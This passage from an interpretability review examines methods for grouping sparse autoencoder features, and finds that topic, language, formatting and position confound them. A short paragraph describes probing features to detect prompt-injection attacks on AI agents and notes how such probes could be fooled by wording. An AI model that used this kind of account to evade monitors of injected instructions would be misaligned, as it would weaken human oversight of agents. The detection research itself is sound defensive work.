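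Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 features of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half by eye. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from its features alone, dropped tokens where none of those features fired, and plotted the leading principal components. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. For the 65,536 features of a Mistral 7B SAE, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours and discarded links with a cosine below 0.5. They inspected around 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and found the day and month circles again, but no other clear example.

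They also turned their definition of an irreducible representation into two numerical tests for a cloud of points in a plane. Write f for a point in the plane and a and b for its coordinates after a rotation:

separability index = min over rotations of I(a; b)

mixture index = max over v, c of P( |v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A low separability index means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent, so the plane probably holds two unrelated features. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow straight band. A high value suggests that the plane combines features that are active on different tokens. A single two-dimensional feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

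One combination of the two indices ranked GPT-2's day, month and year clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Another combination ranked months 105th. The indices are useful for making a shortlist, but several clusters without an obvious meaning score as well as the known circles. The indices also reintroduce a dependence on which features fire together, because the researchers compute them from activations pooled over many texts. Two features linked only by topic are not independent in such a pool, so the separability test can still accept them as a group.

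### Intervening on the circles

The strongest evidence for the day and month planes comes from changing them. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has the circles, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

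In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a plane in which the activations for the starting day formed a circle. They then moved a prompt's point in that plane to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average across prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt that started on the other day.

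They then repeated the weekday experiment with the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so more negative numbers mean a stronger effect. The clustered plane reached −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted to these prompts. When they applied both planes unchanged at layer 6, the clustered plane reached −2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect, at 0.03. A group found without labels can therefore match something the model uses. However, this result validates the weekday cluster and gives little evidence about the thousands of others.

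### Grouping by subspace

Cosine similarity compares two directions at a time and can miss perpendicular directions that lie in the same plane. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Matthew Levinson, instead uses k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means but with a subspace in place of each cluster's centre. It starts with a set of candidate subspaces, assigns each decoder direction to the nearest one, refits the subspaces to their members, and repeats the last two steps.

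Levinson looked for beliefs, meaning the probabilities that a model assigns to several hidden states of the text. With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty and the interior represents mixtures. In a small transformer trained on five independent artificial processes, the method found a separate cluster for each process, although the fit explained anywhere from 31% to 89% of the variance.

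He then clustered the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE and selected 13 candidate clusters with triangular or four-cornered geometry, each containing 4 to 26 features. For comparison, he randomly divided the features into clusters of the same sizes, and three of these random clusters passed the same geometric screening.

The main check tested whether a token's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, including two that passed in both places. None of the three null clusters passed, but with so few of them, this is weak evidence that the candidates differ from chance groupings. If candidates and null clusters were equally likely to pass, the five passes would all fall among the candidates about 29% of the time.

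The check also compares several coordinates with one feature, so a group of unrelated features could pass if each helped with prediction. Levinson raises this possibility for the candidate with the strongest predictive result, a group of 26 features with no clear interpretation.

Only one of the 13 candidates also did well when he intervened on it, and the evidence for it was mixed. This six-feature cluster seems to represent grammatical person. Pushing activations towards a chosen corner scored 0.419 for producing matching text, the highest of any cluster, but one null cluster reached 0.358. The cluster's corner for second-person text was also hard to identify, even in unaltered samples.

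Clustering by direction can also pick up document-level signals. The candidate with the clearest labels separated instructional text, promotional text and metadata, which are properties of whole documents or long passages. It failed the predictive check in both places.

### Learning the groups during training

Both approaches so far try to reassemble objects that an SAE has already split. Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE instead. Their model for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six decoder directions each. At every token, it keeps the 20 groups with the longest activation vectors and sets the others to zero. Training doesn't penalise individual activations within a group, which removes the incentive to add in-between directions. A separate penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

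To measure whether a group keeps an object together, they took ten families, such as weekdays, countries and animals. For each family, they selected the group that best detected it and used that group's activations to predict which member was present. The groups averaged 86.2% accuracy, while the best ordinary SAE reached 68.9% using up to six features. However, the groups' reconstructions preserved slightly less of GPT-2's predictive performance (98.7% against 99.7%), and short descriptions predicted the activity of groups less well than that of ordinary features.

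In Mistral 7B, on prompts that called for a month name, removing the selected month group's subspace from the activation cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing the weekday group's subspace only cut it to 84.7%. The month group therefore has a large and fairly specific effect.

Training can still put several objects in one group. One of the GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the six-dimensional space. These concepts are related, but days and months have separate circles. The objective may even encourage such combinations, because the budget counts active groups. Two unrelated features that often fire on the same tokens count as two when they are in separate groups, but only as one when they share a group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their method recovers a subspace when only one object is present at a time,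 so the proof does not cover objects that co-occur.

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes an earlier attempt with groups of two features on synthetic circles. Each group ended up within the plane of one true circle, but the experiment had other problems. Goodfire, the company behind much of the Ising work, has since developed a similar method called the Block-Sparse Featurizer. It reports that on synthetic data this method finds subspaces during training, whereas Ising regrouping takes extra computation afterwards. That extra computation could be considerable, since a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs.

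### What each side objects to in the other

One argument for grouping by direction is that records of when features fire contain no geometry. Two models could have features that fire on exactly the same tokens but have different decoder directions. The month features might lie in one plane in the first model and point in unrelated directions in the second. No statistic of firing, however well corrected, could be used to distinguish the models. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel similarly argues that the placement of feature vectors carries rich structure that a list of features and their activating examples leaves out.

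Bhalla, Fel and colleagues object that grouping by direction can miss a group, because under capture its features may be nearly perpendicular. Their theorem guaranteeing capture requires low cosines throughout the dictionary, below 1/3 for an object that occupies a plane. The Mistral clustering by Engels and colleagues discards every link with a cosine below 0.5, so it would miss any group that met this condition.

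Subspace clustering doesn't solve this problem. Any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, so two features spanning one is no evidence that they belong together. Directions become informative only when a group has more features than dimensions, for example when eight features all lie in one plane. That happens under tiling and dilution but not under capture. The firing record is also most ambiguous under capture, because a hidden topic produces the same positive couplings. The features of an SAE that represented objects as compactly as possible would therefore be the hardest to group by either method.

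The SAEs that researchers have examined mostly split objects over many features, so grouping could combine evidence from direction and co-activation. Engels and colleagues suggest linking features by the higher of their cosine and Jaccard similarities. This would recover some groups that cosine misses, but it would also admit pairs that fire together only because of a shared topic. Requiring both similarities to be high would exclude more of those pairs, but it would also miss captured groups whose directions are perpendicular.

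## Whether slowness finds anything beyond topic, language and formatting

A text's topic, language and formatting usually stay the same throughout, which makes them slower than any variable that changes within the text. Critics can therefore object that a search for slow features only sorts documents by these properties, and would do so even if the model had no multidimensional objects to find.

### Why document-level signals come first

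A variable with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 has a slowness of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and one with an autocorrelation of 0.99 has a slowness of 0.02. A label for the source document scores 0, so it ranks as slower than both.

Mixing signals makes the problem worse, because the score of a blend lies between the scores of its parts. A document label scores 0, so blending it equally with the variable that scores 0.2 gives a score of 0.1. Adding more of the label always lowers the score, so a search for the slowest direction ends at the label alone.

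Slow feature analysis returns a list of outputs, each uncorrelated with the ones before it, so a real variable can still appear further down the list even if the first outputs track topic, language or formatting. Its position depends on how many document-level signals the model carries, and subject, register and layout could each take up several places.

Selecting groups by energy, as the vision researchers did, removes part of this disadvantage, because the full set of weekday features then scores the same as a document label instead of lower. But equal scores give a researcher no reason to prefer the weekday group to a set of features that mark the text as a diary.

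The link between slow change and topic was found before SAEs were used on language models. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) treated each neuron's activations in BERT, an earlier language model, as a signal over token positions and filtered it by frequency. Low frequencies were good for classifying a document's topic and poor for tagging parts of speech, and high frequencies were the reverse. A middle band worked best for classifying dialogue acts, such as whether an utterance is a question. Variables that change within a text may therefore lie in the middle frequencies, where a search for the slowest features would miss them.

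### What the contrastive loss favours

The Temporal SAE minimises a contrastive loss instead of a slowness loss. SAE activations are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two codes lies between 0 and 1. Each term of the loss is therefore lowest when adjacent tokens have identical codes and different pairs in the batch share no active features.

Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs on about 2,048 tokens per step, which makes 1,024 pairs. With that batch size, the lowest possible value of a term is

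−log [ e / (e + 1,023) ] = 5.93

A code that only names the source document reaches this minimum, provided that every pair in the batch comes from a different document. A code that is the same for every token scores log 1,024 = 6.93. Other codes fall in between:

| What the code names | Value of each term |
|---|---|
| The document | 5.93 |
| One of 100 equally common subjects | 5.95 |
| One of ten equally common subjects | 6.09 |
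| The current weekday, which changes every ten tokens on average | 6.25 |
| One of two equally common languages | 6.55 |
| Nothing (a constant code) | 6.93 |

These figures assume that codes for different values share no features and, for the weekday, that every text has a current day.

Labelling each text with one of 100 subjects gives almost as low a loss as identifying the document itself. A language label alone gives a higher loss than the weekday, even though the language never changes within a text, because half of the other pairs in the batch share it. The loss is therefore lowest for signals that tell many texts apart, and a signal can persist throughout a text without giving a low loss.

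The weekday code loses because different texts share the same day and because the day changes within a text. If the day never changed, the code would still score 6.15, because about a seventh of the other pairs have the same day. The changes add another 0.10, so sharing values across texts raises the score about twice as much as changing within them. This is a problem for finding subspace groups, because a representation of weekdays must give Tuesday the same code in a diary and in a bus timetable to be useful.

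The reconstruction loss penalizes high-level features that only label the document. These features have to reproduce each activation on their own, and a code that is constant within a document can at best reproduce that document's average activation, so all variation from token to token counts as error. This error is probably large, since the part of the activation that Lubana and colleagues predicted from context explained little of the variance by itself.

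A Temporal SAE also has too few high-level features to reserve one for each document in a large corpus, and its encoder receives only one activation at a time, so it has to identify documents by combining general properties that the activation already contains. Subject, language and style work well for this because they distinguish texts and explain some of the variance. This may be why the slow features have sensible descriptions even though the loss has no term for meaning.

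### Drawing the partner from further back

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the loss contributes by changing one part of the training at a time on Pythia-160M and repeating their MMLU probing tests with probes that used only five features. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the normal Temporal SAE.

| Change to the training | Question identity | Subject | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
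| Partner is a random earlier token, fewer than 25 back | +0.11 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Adjacent codes pulled together, with no comparison to other pairs | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| High-level group enlarged from 20% to 50% | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| High-level group reduced from 20% to 10% | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Using a more distant partner requires steadiness over a longer stretch of text. This lowered subject accuracy slightly and raised accuracy on question identity by 0.11, whereas we would expect subject accuracy to rise if steadiness were a sign of meaning. The second row is consistent with the calculation above, in which much of the information about which question a token belongs to comes from the comparison with other texts.

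A more favourable reading is that a code that distinguishes two biology questions may capture finer meaning than the subject label, since the questions ask different things. The probe can't distinguish this from a code for wording or layout, because every question appears in only one form. Rewriting each question in several ways and testing whether its code stays the same would help. The paper also reports these differences without error bars, so the −0.02 for subject may be noise.

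### Texts joined from different sources

If slow features follow the document, breaking up the document should make them faster. In the splicing experiment by Luo and colleagues, the signal along a feature's decoder direction decayed roughly as a power of the distance in tokens, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 in sequences joined from different documents. On these curves, the signal 64 tokens after a feature fires is 26% of its one-token value in natural text, but only 2% to 3% in the joined sequences.

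Most of the long-range persistence therefore depends on continuity beyond the sentence, but what persists is still unclear. Joining unrelated sentences disrupts topic and formatting. It would also disrupt other information that carries across sentences, such as the current day in a diary. Language probably plays little part, because the researchers used the Pile, an English-language corpus that mixes papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions.

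The same researchers measured how much earlier activations improve reconstruction. They corrected an ordinary SAE's reconstruction with a fitted contribution from the features active at the previous token. This removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma, while using activations from unrelated documents removed none. On Gemma the gain fell to 0.02% at a distance of 16 tokens. Earlier activations from the same document therefore help only slightly, perhaps because the current activation already contains most of what persists.

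Luo and colleagues also looked at subject boundaries directly, by joining one sentence each from college biology, college physics, business ethics and high-school government. They subtracted the sequence's average representation and compared the similarity of token pairs from the same subject with that of pairs from different subjects. For the slowest 1% of features in the Persistent SAE on Gemma, the gap was 0.57 with the accumulated states but only 0.03 with the same features' token-wise activations (0.17 within subjects and 0.14 across them). The high-level group of the Temporal SAE had a gap of 0.14.

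The researchers conclude that accumulation turns weak local evidence into a clear representation of the subject. This is possible because averaging cancels noise, but a running average also makes neighbouring states similar even when it has no evidence to accumulate. If the activations were independent noise and each sentence had 25 tokens, a running average with coefficient λ = 0.8 would produce a gap of about 0.27, and one with λ = 0.9 a gap of about 0.49. The paper's example slow features for Gemma have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. Much of the gap of 0.57 may therefore reflect only that tokens on the same subject were adjacent. The figure also comes from a single sequence.

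Another test in the same paper avoids this artefact. For each feature of the Persistent SAE, the researchers found its eight "partners", the features that most often fired within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. They then joined 256-token segments of MMLU questions, so that a new document either continued the subject or changed it. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with similar firing rates and timescales showed no difference. The original feature showed a smaller difference than its partners.

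This is good evidence that the features carry information about subject that doesn't depend on unbroken text. It is also a clear case of the confound, because the researchers grouped features by how they vary together across tokens and got topics. The three example groups are about sports, clinical studies and family. The researchers chose them to cover different topics, so they don't show that every group is a topic, but the boundary experiment covers partners in general.

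### Does averaging do all the work?

If a slow feature is mainly a running average, averaging an ordinary SAE's activations in the same way should work just as well. Luo and colleagues tested this on Gemma. They kept a trained SAE's encoder fixed, averaged its activations over time, and repeated the subject-probing test on joined MMLU questions. The table gives the probes' AUC for different shares of the dictionary and the share of variance each model's reconstruction explains.

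| Representation | Order in which features enter | 1% | 10% | 100% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with a learned λ for each feature | Slowest first | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
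| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the full dictionary, plain averaging scores higher, at 0.91 against 0.83. Ordinary features contain plenty of information about the subject, and a fixed average is enough to recover it. But averaging also blurs everything that changes quickly, which makes reconstruction worse. Even with a refitted decoder, the averaged activations explain only 33% of the variance.

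The argument for learned timescales relies on small feature budgets, where it compares selected features with random ones. The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features reaches 0.80, while a random 1% of the averaged ordinary features reaches 0.64. When both sets are random, the averaged features lead by 0.64 to 0.56.

Ranking the features of an ordinary SAE by their learned λ did not help much, which suggests that joint training collects subject information in a few slow features. But this comparison is also not quite fair, because the λ values were learned from reconstruction alone, with the encoder fixed, so the baseline may average much less than it would with λ = 0.9. A better baseline would rank the ordinary features by persistence and then average all of them with λ = 0.9.

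The label in this test is the subject, so whichever method is better, a perfect score would show only that slow features summarize topic efficiently. It would not show whether they capture other variables.

The prompt-injection test comes closer to answering this question, because an AI agent reading a malicious instruction is an event in the context. Luo and colleagues also left out successful attacks, so a probe could not rely on detecting the agent's harmful action. However, there were only two types of attack, and the harmless runs contained no injected text. A probe could therefore pass by detecting a lasting trace of the attacks' typical wording. Including harmless instructions in the same style would test whether the features respond to the threat or the style.

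### Language

Language is probably the clearest case of features varying together without a shared object, because it changes how often so many features fire at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2 1B for features tied to one of 15 languages. They used SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, instead of on the residual stream.

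To be selected, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. Its firing rate in every other language also had to be less than half of its highest rate. Of about two million features across all layers, 540 met these criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers. These features identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for that task.

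Andrylie and colleagues report that features for the same language often fire on the same tokens, and that some have moderately or highly correlated activations. We would expect any features that are each active on a large share of a language's tokens to fire together often. According to their automatic descriptions, one of the English features responds to conversational fragments, filler words and idioms, and another responds to numbers, dates, conjunctions and similar elements of formal writing. It is hard to see these two features as coordinates of one variable, even though both belong to English.

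Pooling several languages inflates the statistics further. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of 15 languages, and two features fire only in Turkish, each independently on 30% of Turkish tokens. Their co-activation ratio over the whole corpus is 15 and their Pearson correlation is 0.29. If Turkish made up only 1% of the corpus, the ratio would be 100. A researcher can remove this effect by computing the statistics for one language at a time. Any correlation that remains needs another explanation.

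Activating several features of one language together can shift the model's output towards that language. The 540 features may represent the values of a single variable, language, as a defender of grouping could argue, but steering can't establish this. Many separate features, each making Turkish words a little more likely, would have the same combined effect as a single representation of language.

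### Formatting and length

The evidence on formatting is less clear. In the Persistent SAEs, the code and markup features that Luo and colleagues selected as examples are among the fastest, though they should be among the slowest if formatting were simply another slow signal. On Pythia, a feature for SQL commands that create tables has λ = 0.0004, and one for the word "function" in JavaScript has λ = 0.05. On Gemma, a feature for the terms of software licences, a common kind of boilerplate, has λ = 0.001. These are hand-picked examples with clear descriptions, so they don't show how formatting features behave in general.

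A feature for one piece of code syntax fires on a few tokens and stops, so it is fast. But program files contain many such tokens and novels contain almost none, so the rates of all these features rise and fall together from document to document. The medical example in the first section showed that the sum of twenty fast features can be slow if they share a document type. Filtering out features that are individually fast might therefore exclude most code features, while searching for slow groups would bring them back as one large group.

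Slow features also tend to fire at structural tokens. Luo and colleagues divided the features into fifths by λ and counted how often each group fired at each part of speech. After adjusting for how common each part of speech is, slower features fired more often at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones at nouns. Luo and colleagues connect this to evidence that language models gather context at such positions. If so, two slow features may fire together because both are active at full stops, whatever topics they represent.

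Formatting can also vary within a document. When Bhalla and colleagues plotted the most active Temporal SAE features over a biology question, they noticed a periodic pattern that followed the multiple-choice options. Subtracting each feature's average over the document would not remove this pattern, so features that follow the layout of the options would still correlate with each other.

Length came up when the same researchers used their Temporal SAE to study a human preference dataset, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two replies from an AI assistant. Bhalla and colleagues averaged each feature over each reply and listed the features most active in rejected replies relative to chosen ones. Some were expected, such as crime and violent behaviour, but transition words, legal and formal language, and quotations had no obvious link to harm.

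Reply length seems to be the explanation. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a short, irrelevant one, and they preferred the short one. The difference in length between the two replies correlated more strongly with the unexpected features than with the safety-related ones.

This result helps someone auditing the dataset because it reveals a flaw in the data, but it is also a warning for someone grouping features, since transition words, legal language and quotations would rise and fall together across these replies because of a rule that the raters followed. Averaging over a reply doesn't automatically make longer replies score higher, so the correlation with length must have another cause. Longer replies may contain different kinds of writing, or some features may fire more at later positions.

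### When topic is the target

One could reply that topic is a legitimate thing to look for. Girrbach and Akata (2026) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* and argue that SAE features are best understood as topics.

They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a classic statistical model in which each document has its own mixture of topics and each word comes from one of them. Their version replaces words with small vectors. A document's embedding (a single vector that summarises it) is the sum of many contributions, each pointing in the direction of one topic and having a random strength. They let the contributions become more numerous and individually smaller, assume that the topics' total strengths are independent, and ask which strengths are most probable given the embedding D. With suitable priors, the answer minimises

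‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ)

where the columns of W are the topic directions, a holds the non-negative strengths, σ² is the noise variance and β sets the penalty. This is the training objective of an SAE that penalises the sum of its activations.

The derivation shows that an SAE can be a topic model, but not that its features are topics. The same objective follows whenever a vector is a sum of components whose amplitudes are independent, non-negative and exponentially distributed, and those components could just as well be edges in an image or grammatical cases. The derivation also assumes that features are independent, which excludes the dependence that grouping methods look for.

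The practical results are stronger. Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs on document embeddings from five text collections, linked each feature to a distribution over words, and merged features with similar words into topics. They then showed a judging model five words from a topic and one intruder, so chance accuracy was about 17%. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruder 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best competing method. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

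These experiments used one vector per document, so they can't show how features behave from token to token. Girrbach and Akata also acknowledge that document embeddings contain sentiment, length and style, which their topics may reflect. So a researcher who wants topics still has to separate them from formatting and length.

Topic can also change within a text. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that labels the topic of every token as a model writes. They generated 10,000 synthetic exchanges covering seven business topics, such as law, finance and healthcare, with an average of 2.65 topics per exchange. They trained a small network to predict the labels from the SAE features of Gemma-3 models. To keep the network from relying on phrases such as "on a separate note", they had a quarter of the exchanges with several topics change topic without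 any marker.

When Mallagundla and Patel inserted asides, removed topics or reordered sections, the monitor lost at most five points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The monitor also worked on text that the model wrote itself, although the monitor was trained only on text from another model. They needed networks several times larger to match its performance using raw activations instead of SAE features.

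This result shows that SAE features can follow a variable that changes during a text, as the case for slowness requires, but the variable is still topic. Within these exchanges, features for invoices and features for refunds would rise and fall together as the topic changed, even though each exchange is a single document. Restricting the analysis to co-variation within documents would therefore not remove topic as a confound when grouping features.

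### Concepts that fire at scattered tokens

The other reply is that slowness between neighbouring tokens is the wrong test for meaning, because a conceptual feature that fires at scattered positions looks fast even when the concept applies throughout. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* averages over a whole turn of a conversation. This acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps what many tokens share and discards what distinguishes them.

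Some of the features a turn-averaged SAE finds go beyond subject matter. One test reply stated, wrongly, that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. An ordinary SAE's most active features on this reply concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE also had features for confident mathematical errors and for wrong answers to puzzles about excluded digits. Being wrong is neither a topic nor a format, although the second feature is narrow enough to depend on this type of puzzle. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* selected its examples by hand to show the contrast, so we can't infer from them how common such features are.

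Formatting survives the averaging as well. For a blog outline on car safety, one of the leading turn-averaged features described outlines with Roman numerals.

The paper's larger evaluation compared lists of feature descriptions on 2,000 turns. A judging model chose the turn-averaged list as the more complete description in 88% of comparisons with other lists. But averaging loses details that identify a turn. When the judge had to match a list to the right text out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary features ranked by their strongest activation.

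Averaging loses information, including the value of a variable that changes within a turn. Any diary that spends equal time on each day of the week will have an average position close to the centre of the weekday circle. A turn-averaged SAE could learn that weekdays matter in the text, but not that they form a circle. Averaging helps to find concepts whose evidence is scattered, but it hides the kind of object that grouping is supposed to recover.

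*Beyond Token Scale* trains SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, and varies what the SAEs predict. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average for its own chunk. A Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average for the neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so no information passes between them.

In one test, each method had to find the other chunk from the same document among candidates of equal length, though the two chunks had few words in common. The right chunk was among the top five for 77.0% of queries with the Cross-Chunk SAE and 64.1% with a Temporal SAE. But this is the task on which a document label would do best. Cross-Chunk training has much the same bias as the contrastive loss, since anything neighbouring passages share, including genre and style, helps with the prediction.

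A test on reasoning gives better evidence of something beyond topic. The researchers looked for features that detect backtracking, where a passage abandons one plan and tries another. They rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the Temporal SAE and an ordinary SAE detected it in fewer than 5%. The researchers also wrote passages that kept the cue words but contained no backtracking, and the Mean-Chunk feature mostly did not respond to them.

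Backtracking happens at a particular point in a text, so neither the document's language nor its general subject should reveal it. The successful method averages a chunk and reconstructs the average, with no training signal for steadiness from one chunk to the next. The Temporal SAE, which is trained to give adjacent tokens similar codes, had the highest detection rate on the original passages but failed when the cue words disappeared. In this case, looking at a longer stretch of text helped, but training for similarity between neighbouring tokens did not.

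## How position and causal masking make unrelated features vary together

Topic, language and formatting mainly differ between texts, but position varies in the same way within every text, because almost all texts have a first token, a tenth and a hundredth. If two unrelated features both fire mostly near the start, they will vary together in every text.

The arithmetic is the same as in the medical example from the first section. Suppose every text is 100 tokens long, and two features each fire independently with probability 0.3 on the first ten tokens and 0.01 on the rest. Over the pooled tokens, their co-activation ratio is again about 6 and their correlation 0.20. All of this covariance is within documents, because every document has the same expected average, whereas in the medical example it was all between documents. Subtracting each document's mean removes the effect of a constant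 topic, but it doesn't remove the link between these two features.

### How position gets into the activations

In an attention head, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The head scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens it may attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Only the causal mask makes this computation depend on token order, so designers usually supply position separately.

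GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer, so position is in its residual stream from the start. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the later move to rotary encodings, which add no vector to the input. Instead, the model splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair. In the notation of *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), the model rotates the ℓ-th pair of a token at position i by the angle i·θ_ℓ, where θ_ℓ is a fixed frequency. Because the query and key both rotate, their score depends on position only through the distance between them. Gemma-2, Pythia and the Llama models use rotary encodings.

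A rotary model therefore has no built-in signal for absolute position, but it acquires one anyway. The first evidence came from models with no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors. They then trained small networks to predict each token's position from the activations. These networks failed at the input but succeeded within four layers, and by the middle of the model they predicted position about as accurately as they did in the model with learned vectors.

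Haviv and colleagues suspected that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before each position. To test this, they trained a model whose tokens can attend in both directions. Its perplexity was 147 without position encodings and about 4 with them.

Chi, Fan and colleagues showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) that this signal doesn't have to be learned. They fed random vectors into an untrained transformer without position encodings and could still read position from its activations. In an untrained head the attention weights are nearly equal, so at position m the head averages m unrelated values. The variance of that average is proportional to 1/m, so the size of the output is a clue to position.

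Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the same kind of leakage in trained rotary models in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They fitted attention scores with one free value for each distance between query and key, then measured how much more of the variance the absolute positions explained. In the most affected heads, this was 5% for Llama-3.2-1B, 11% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% for Mistral-7B. The average for Llama was 1.2%, and it was about the same on random tokens, so the leakage doesn't depend on meaning. Most of the leakage was in the first 25 tokens.

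Ruscio and colleagues trace the leakage to two sources. One is the causal mask, which makes the number of tokens sharing the attention grow with position. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its activation is a fixed function of that token, and later heads read this activation. The first token also has extreme activations, which the next section covers. For queries among the first five tokens, the mask accounted for 80% of the leakage in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. These shares are approximate because the two sources are hard to separate. The measure is defined on attention scores before normalisation, so the mask can affect it only through what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

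### Position as a curve in activation space

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts. For the token at position t of text c:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position mean pos(t) is the average over texts at position t, minus μ, and the document mean ctx(c) is the average over positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting all three.

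In most layers, the position means lie along a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupies only a few dimensions. The table gives averages over layers on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Relative size compares the position means with the activations (minus μ), each measured along its own strongest direction. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between position means and document means.

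| Model | Dimensions of the position means | Relative size | Overlap with document means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

GPT-2 and BERT add learned position vectors to the input, while BLOOM and Llama 2 supply position inside attention. The position means are much smaller in BLOOM and Llama 2, but they still form a curve that spans about ten dimensions. Song and Zhong also fed random tokens to BLOOM and found a similar low-dimensional, smooth structure.

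In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how the curve forms in versions of the small model TinyLlama with different position encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position means. By the seventh layer, tokens at all positions did. In the rotary version, removing the position component of the first four tokens inside attention changed the position means of tokens beyond the 256th almost completely, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.17 to the originals. Removing it from the next 250 or so tokens left the similarity at 0.99.

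This suggests that later tokens get their position information from the first few. But removing the first four tokens' entire values left a similarity of 0.84, so it did less damage than removing only their position component. Part of the drop to 0.17 may therefore come from giving the model vectors that never occurred in training.

A method that returned exactly the features that cover the curve would have found a genuine subspace group, because the curve is slow and low-dimensional and represents one variable. Position becomes a confound when features for other things join the group, which they can do because their activity also drifts along the text.

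### SAE features that track position

Some SAE features track position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they correlated the activation's component along each feature's decoder direction with the distance from the start of the context, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They counted a feature as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation was above 0.4. Features that track position within the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, and features that track position within the whole context appeared throughout the model.

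The paragraph features did not respond to newlines that the researchers added purely as formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. Such features reset many times in a text, so correcting for a token's position in the context would not remove correlations between features that share this cycle.

If two features each have a correlation of 0.4 with position, are otherwise independent, and are linearly related to position, their correlation with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It rises to 0.64 if each has a correlation of 0.8 with position.

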